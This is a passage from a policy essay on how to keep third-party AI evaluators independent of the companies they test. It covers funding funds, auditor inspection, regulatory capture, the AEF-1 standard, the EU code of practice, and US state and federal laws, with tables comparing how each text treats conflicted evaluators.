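Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose combining the two approaches in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, but companies would choose whether to pay the fee that funds it. Garcia and Siegel Singh want government to oversee private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But because the fee is optional, a company with something to hide may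 stay out unless joining brings a benefit, such as protection from lawsuits.

### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator can be careless even if the company has no say in its appointment. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The new body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that California will make AI auditors register from 2029. Registration is a much weaker check than inspecting their work.

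Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that did not let the PCAOB inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. These auditors' clients still chose and paid them, so inspection seems worthwhile even without a pooled fund.

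Inspectors have conflicts of interest too. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It altered some of its past work before the inspectors could see it, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. A body that inspected AI evaluators would need to keep its random selections secret and make its staff wait before taking jobs with an evaluator.

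Inspection also needs penalties large enough to deter leniency. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that the credit-rating agencies had government certification before 2008, but their penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. He also cites a fine of just $745,000 for FTX's accountants. With the 5% chance of exposure assumed in the earlier illustration, a fine of that size would cost an evaluator an expected $37,250, against a $540,000 gain from leniency.

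Losing a licence would hurt far more, but the threat may not be credible. Scholl argues that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. An AI regulator with only two evaluators qualified to test for biological risks would be just as reluctant to ban one. It could instead suspend the people responsible and let the rest of the organisation keep working.

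### When the administrator is captured

A single administrator concentrates power. An evaluator that offends Anthropic today can still work with OpenAI, but one that offended the administrator of a compulsory fund might have no other customer. If an industry or a political faction gained control of the administrator, it could influence every evaluation.

Recent events at the PCAOB show how this might happen. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, as the board's chairman (SEC, 2026). EY is one of the largest firms the board inspects. In June the board proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate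 and other offices*). Its budget for 2027 is about 12% lower than in 2025.

These changes don't prove that the audit firms have captured the board. Logothetis retired from EY in 2019, and the board needs members who understand how audits work. The board's enforcement activity had already fallen to a multiyear low in 2025, before his appointment, according to PR Newswire's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended the lower budget as a way to avoid excessive burdens on business, a view that an elected government may legitimately hold. But whatever the motive, auditors now face a weaker overseer, and the compulsory fee did not prevent that.

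The best protection against a captured administrator is probably to keep other evaluators outside its control. METR could continue to rely on donations and publish its own assessments, which readers could compare with the fund's. The administrator could also choose among qualified bidders by lottery, which would leave it less room to favour anyone.

### When evaluators lack skill, trust or numbers

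Even an independently assigned evaluator learns little from a bad test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems get more complex. Kalkar and colleagues accept that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet. They suggest measuring evaluators' performance by hiding simulated cases in their ordinary work. An administrator could then use these scores, rather than reputation, to choose an evaluator.

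Having an administrator assign evaluators could also reduce trust. METR's access at Anthropic grew out of years of working together, and staff may be less open with an evaluator they don't know. The company could answer every question literally and volunteer nothing, and arbitration would help only where the evaluator knows what to ask for.

Some of the public may not trust the assigned evaluator either. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. An administrator that often assigned such evaluators would face the same accusation, but excluding them would rule out many of the most experienced people. It could instead pair them with evaluators from other backgrounds, such as computer security firms, and publish any disagreements between them.

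The shortage of evaluators especially limits rotation. If only two evaluators can test for biological risks, a three-year limit makes them swap clients, and each knows it will later return to its former one. A lottery works better here because a lenient report doesn't improve an evaluator's chance of getting the next job, as long as two evaluators are qualified and the company can't veto either. Neither method works if only one evaluator is qualified.

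Rotation also achieves less if the evaluators resemble each other, because a new evaluator with the same donors, board members and former employers brings less of a fresh perspective. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive, Page Hedley, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of METR's funders.

A fund could gradually increase the supply of evaluators. In the illustration, $4 million a year goes to new methods, training and new evaluators. If half of that paid for training at $100,000 a person, the fund would train 20 people a year, or 60 after three years, which is more than the 48 it needs. The fund could require trainees to work as evaluators for two years or repay the cost of their training, so that they don't immediately leave for AI companies.

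## What standards, laws and voluntary accords require

A compulsory pooled fund for AI evaluations would need a law, and no legislature seems to have passed one. Outside evaluators work under a standard they wrote themselves, guidance from AI companies, a European code of practice, a few state laws and the White House accord. Nearly all of these call for independence, but few specify which ties would compromise it.

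Three hypothetical evaluators make the texts easier to compare. The first gets 60% of its income in fixed fees from the AI company it is testing. The second gets no money from the company, but 60% of its income comes from a donor who owns shares in it. The third gets 60% from a contract with a ministry that is trying to persuade the company to build data centres. None of their staff has a personal tie to the company.

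### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues from METR, SecureBio and elsewhere wrote the AEF-1 standard, whose first version dates from December 2025. They are among the people who best know how a company can obstruct a test, but they also have to follow the standard, so they had little reason to include a rule that would disqualify them.

SecureBio has adopted AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard:

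- It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses payment from others. It discloses which, and never accepts money that depends on the result.
- It does not let any AI company exercise organisational or financial control over its work.
- It asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited, its report has to mention this.
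- It chooses the methods and writes its own report. The company can have confidential business information removed, but not a result it dislikes.

SecureBio also voluntarily keeps some test questions entirely private and doesn't give companies the solutions to its other private tests. Epoch AI would have avoided much of the trouble over FrontierMath if it had done the same.

The last of the four conditions is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's current work for Anthropic, because Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes from that work. This right is broader than a right to remove secrets. Unless the contract limits Anthropic's reasons for refusing, Anthropic could block a finding it disliked. An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 by itself, but it needs the company's agreement to meet some of the conditions.

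Evaluators have more bargaining power if they all insist on the same terms. If every qualified evaluator insists on control of its own report, a company that wants a skilled biosecurity test can't easily go elsewhere. But this only works if the evaluators who accept worse terms lack the skill to run the test.

AEF-1 requires anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, to recuse themselves, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Bak-Coleman found several gaps in the standard. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. The standard also doesn't require donors to disclose their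 stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with the example of a family. A brother and sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Whether AEF-1 would allow all of this depends partly on its wording. The sister's shares would disqualify her brother if she counts as immediate family. American rules for financial auditors define that term as only a spouse or partner and dependants, which would exclude her. AEF-1 does not seem to cover the job offer or the father's money. The Forum could address the first by copying the auditors' employment rules, and the second by asking evaluators to report what their main donors own.

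The AI Evaluator Forum closed one gap for embedded evaluators in its open letter of September 2026, which opposes ownership or control by any leading AI company, including a competitor of the company being evaluated. The Forum also wants each company to embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish where they disagree. That would help readers more than another disclosure rule. But evaluators report on their own compliance with AEF-1, and one that breaks a condition risks little more than embarrassment.

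### Guidance from the AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors, who can confirm a company's own tests, examine its safety claims with different methods, or supply skills and staff it lacks.

Independence matters much less for the third use, since an outsider who helps the company design its tests is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company. But a system card may call all three uses "third-party" work, so a reader who learns that outside biologists took part still has to find out whether they checked the company's conclusions or helped produce them.

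The guidance lists "independence of judgment" among the features of an effective assessment, but sets no rules on assessors' fees, shareholdings or later jobs. It lets companies decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and recommends giving assessors only the information they need. It leaves funding models and protocols for sharing findings to future work. It allows a company's own employees to carry out the assessments that use different methods from the original tests, if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that ran those tests. The company pays these employees' salaries and probably gives them shares.

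The Forum published this in August 2025, a year before the promises of embedded evaluation, and presents it as a description of what its members do, not as a standard. It is still weaker than AEF-1 on every kind of conflict.

OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), covers how to assess a model's capabilities and safeguards and whether a test is valid. Technical advice can't show whether the evaluator was free to report a bad result, though a good test is useful whoever pays for it.

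### The European code and its two exceptions

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. Since July 2025, companies have been able to sign a code of practice to show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duties are compulsory, and the European AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

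A company that signs agrees to let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model in addition to its own tests. The code allows two exceptions.

The first exemption from external evaluation applies if the new model is as safe as, or safer than, an existing model whose risks are acceptable. The company makes this comparison itself, largely with its own tests. If those tests miss a new danger, the new model will look as safe as the old one, and the company can skip the external evaluation that might have found the danger.

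The second applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find one. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators, but a company could exploit it by offering, for example, four days of access and insisting on approving the report. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 might refuse, and after the 20 days the company could go ahead without them. The code also requires adequate access and time, so the AI Office could object, but only if it learned what the company had offered. Publishing the terms of each call would make such abuse easy to see.

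The company appoints the evaluator, and the code provides no other source of funding. Koivula and Tlaie note that demand for independent assessments is growing without a suitable way to fund them. Accepting a fixed fee therefore can't by itself disqualify an evaluator, because hardly anyone could then do the work. It is harder to decide how much an evaluator may depend on such fees. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report from an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

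The AI Act itself goes further, allowing the Commission to evaluate a model and appoint outside experts to do the work. Those experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems, and the company whose model is being evaluated has no say in choosing them. But the Commission would use this power in particular investigations, not for every new model.

European law can also be much more specific about auditors. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor may not have sold the platform services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. If a similar rule on related services applied to AI companies, Accenture would have to show that promoting Claude was unrelated to evaluating it.

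### State laws in the United States

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and would-be IVOs must have the designation by 2028. Companies do not have to use an IVO. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

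Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislator behind both laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend, in November, whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. California has begun to decide who may audit AI before defining an adequate audit, and its definition of independence could be strict or very loose.

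Illinois is the only state so far to make AI companies hire an outside auditor. SB 315 became law in July 2026 and, from 2028, requires the largest companies to undergo a yearly audit of catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the AI companies.

"Financially independent" more likely rules out shares, loans and heavy reliance on one client than all payment from AI companies. If it ruled out all such payment, someone else would have to pay for the audits, and Kalkar and colleagues mention no such source in their summary of the law. European rules for financial auditors offer a possible measure of heavy reliance. If one major client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for three years in a row, the firm has to tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards.

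Few AI evaluators could keep every client below 15% of their income. An evaluator with four equally large AI companies as its only clients gets 25% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below the limit, and there may not be seven companies large enough for the Illinois law to cover. Otherwise, it would need other income, such as grants or work for businesses that use AI. A strict reading of the Illinois law would therefore favour large accounting firms, for which an AI audit would be a tiny part of their revenue, over specialists who know more about AI models.

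Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in May 2026. Its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against standards set by the state. Companies take part voluntarily, but one that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to be assessed, but a company facing an expensive lawsuit would also have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The limit of five IVOs should make this harder.

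Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company could comply with this kind of rule by disclosing that it uses very few outside evaluators, so such laws can make poor practice more visible but don't make the evaluators more independent.

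Other states have gone less far. Virginia commissioned a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs). An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so a company could look for one that didn't assess the risks the company handled worst.

### What a licence can certify

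Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients choosing an evaluator "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown would build an accreditation system first. Fathom campaigns for IVOs and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Brown's point is hard to dispute because the field relies on reputation and personal networks.

A licence can certify that an evaluator has skilled staff, protects secrets and follows rules on conflicts of interest, but it can't yet certify that the evaluator measures models against an accepted standard, because in most areas none exists. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she works with the client to define what counts as good. Financial auditors, by contrast, check accounts against published rules that their clients didn't write. An AI company that helps set the pass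 mark can influence the result even if its evaluator is licensed and has no conflicts.

Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing each IVO only for particular kinds of work, so one licensed to assess AI tutors couldn't automatically test for hacking. An IVO also couldn't sell a company advice on fixing the faults it had found. The licensing body would not run evaluations itself, because if it did, it could favour its own methods or compete with the organisations it licensed.

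Licensing also makes evaluators dependent on the licensing body. If a state agency can end an evaluator's business by withdrawing its licence, the evaluator may hesitate to embarrass that agency, for example by criticising an AI system the state has bought. Publishing the reasons for each licensing decision and giving evaluators a right of appeal would reduce this pressure.

### Two federal proposals

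The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI companies to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed through the Department of Commerce. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it at that stage in October. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

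With a new model released about every two months, one assessment under the bill would have to cover about three releases. The Commerce Department, which promotes these companies' exports, would also decide who may evaluate the companies, and it could choose to license only evaluators with lenient methods.

The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, dated June 2026. It would have CAISI license evaluators, which would break the rule Kalkar and colleagues propose, because CAISI also tests models itself. The draft would also override some state AI laws. If those included SB 315, Illinois could lose its mandatory audits before the first one took place.

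Under the same draft, nobody could sue a licensed IVO except for wilful misconduct. Fathom argues that unclear liability keeps evaluators out of the market, and a small nonprofit probably could not survive one large lawsuit over a catastrophe. But immunity also reduces the penalty for being caught after a lenient report, which in the earlier illustration is one of the few deterrents to leniency. A narrower rule could protect evaluators from lawsuits by the companies they assess while leaving them liable, up to an insurable limit, to people harmed by a careless report.

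Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator judged a disaster possible but not imminent, the government might not act. A company would therefore have a strong reason to dispute the word "imminent" before the report came out.

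### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord is not legally binding, so no court or agency can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

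Each company can therefore decide which evaluators count as independent and how much work they do. A company could hire Accenture, METR or an accounting firm that already advises it, and in each case claim to have kept its word. If a company falsely told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its practices, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deception. The commission would have a much weaker case against a company that kept putting off the audit.

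Kalkar and colleagues worry that the accord could reduce the value of independent verification by endorsing corporate self-regulation. That could happen if the public takes any outside report as proof of safety. But the accord gives evaluators a promise they can cite when a company refuses them access.

For now, an evaluator's main protection is its contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the contract cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, and also suggests rotating evaluators. A court could enforce such a contract, unlike the accord, but the company being evaluated helps to write it and can refuse to sign.

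### The texts compared

| Text | Who must use an outside evaluator | Who chooses and pays | Rule on ties | Who checks | Date or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Nobody | Usually the company chooses; it may pay a fixed fee | Bars pay that depends on results and control by the company under evaluation; recusal for direct shares; disclosure of fees, ownership by a competitor and other conflicts | Evaluators report on themselves | December 2025 |
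| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Nobody | The company chooses | "Independence of judgment" | Nobody | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, with two exceptions | The company appoints | Evaluators must be independent and external | European AI Office | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A company that wants an IVO | IVOs must show independence | Government Operations Agency | Designation by 2028 |
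| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Leaves this to other laws and contracts | Auditors must register | Government Operations Agency | Registration by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI companies, yearly | Probably the company | Auditors must be "financially independent" | No licensing body | From 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | The state approves up to five IVOs | The state decides whom to approve | Department of Consumer Protection | Passed in May 2026 |
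| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The company | The company explains how it uses outsiders | Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | The largest AI companies, twice a year | IVOs need a federal licence | Depends on the licence | Department of Commerce | Bill |
| White House accord | Six companies promised to | The company | "Independent" | Nobody can enforce it | September 2026 |

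Illinois is the only state in the table that will require companies to use an outside evaluator, and its first audits are more than a year away. Most of the other texts cover only companies or evaluators that volunteer, and companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

### Which texts would catch the three evaluators

| Text | 60% from the company | 60% from a donor with shares in it | 60% from a ministry courting it |
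|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Passes if it discloses the fees, unless 60% counts as financial control | Passes, and the shares can stay undisclosed | Passes, perhaps with disclosure |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| EU code of practice | Fails if the AI Office treats 60% as dependence | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| California SB 813 | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
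| Illinois SB 315 | Probably fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Depends on the department | Depends on the department | Depends on the department |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence |
| White House accord | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides |

This table omits AB 1405 and the RAISE Act because registering auditors or describing how a company uses them does not by itself exclude anyone.

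The Illinois law would probably cover the first evaluator, and the European code might. Under AEF-1, readers would at least learn about the fees. No text clearly covers the other two evaluators, because these rules mainly address influence from the AI company. The donor and the ministry are not AI companies, even though both would gain if the company did well.

The third evaluator might even do better than the others when it applies for a licence. Officials tend to trust an organisation that already works for the government, and the ministry's contract would look like proof of competence. The licensing agency may also share the ministry's wish for investment, as the Commerce Department would under the FRONTIER AI Act.

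The disclosure suggested earlier for METR's largest donors would reveal all three conflicts if it covered every source that provides more than 10% of an evaluator's income, and listed both the shares that source holds in the company and any other business it has with the company. The first evaluator would report its fees, the second its donor's shares, and the third the ministry's negotiations over data centres.

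Such a rule would also have to treat money passed through a charitable fund as coming from the original donor. Otherwise, a shareholder could give through several funds and stay below 10% in each. The evaluator would also need a right to ask its funders about their interests, since it may not know what a donor owns or what a ministry is negotiating. If a funder refused to answer, the evaluator could report the refusal.
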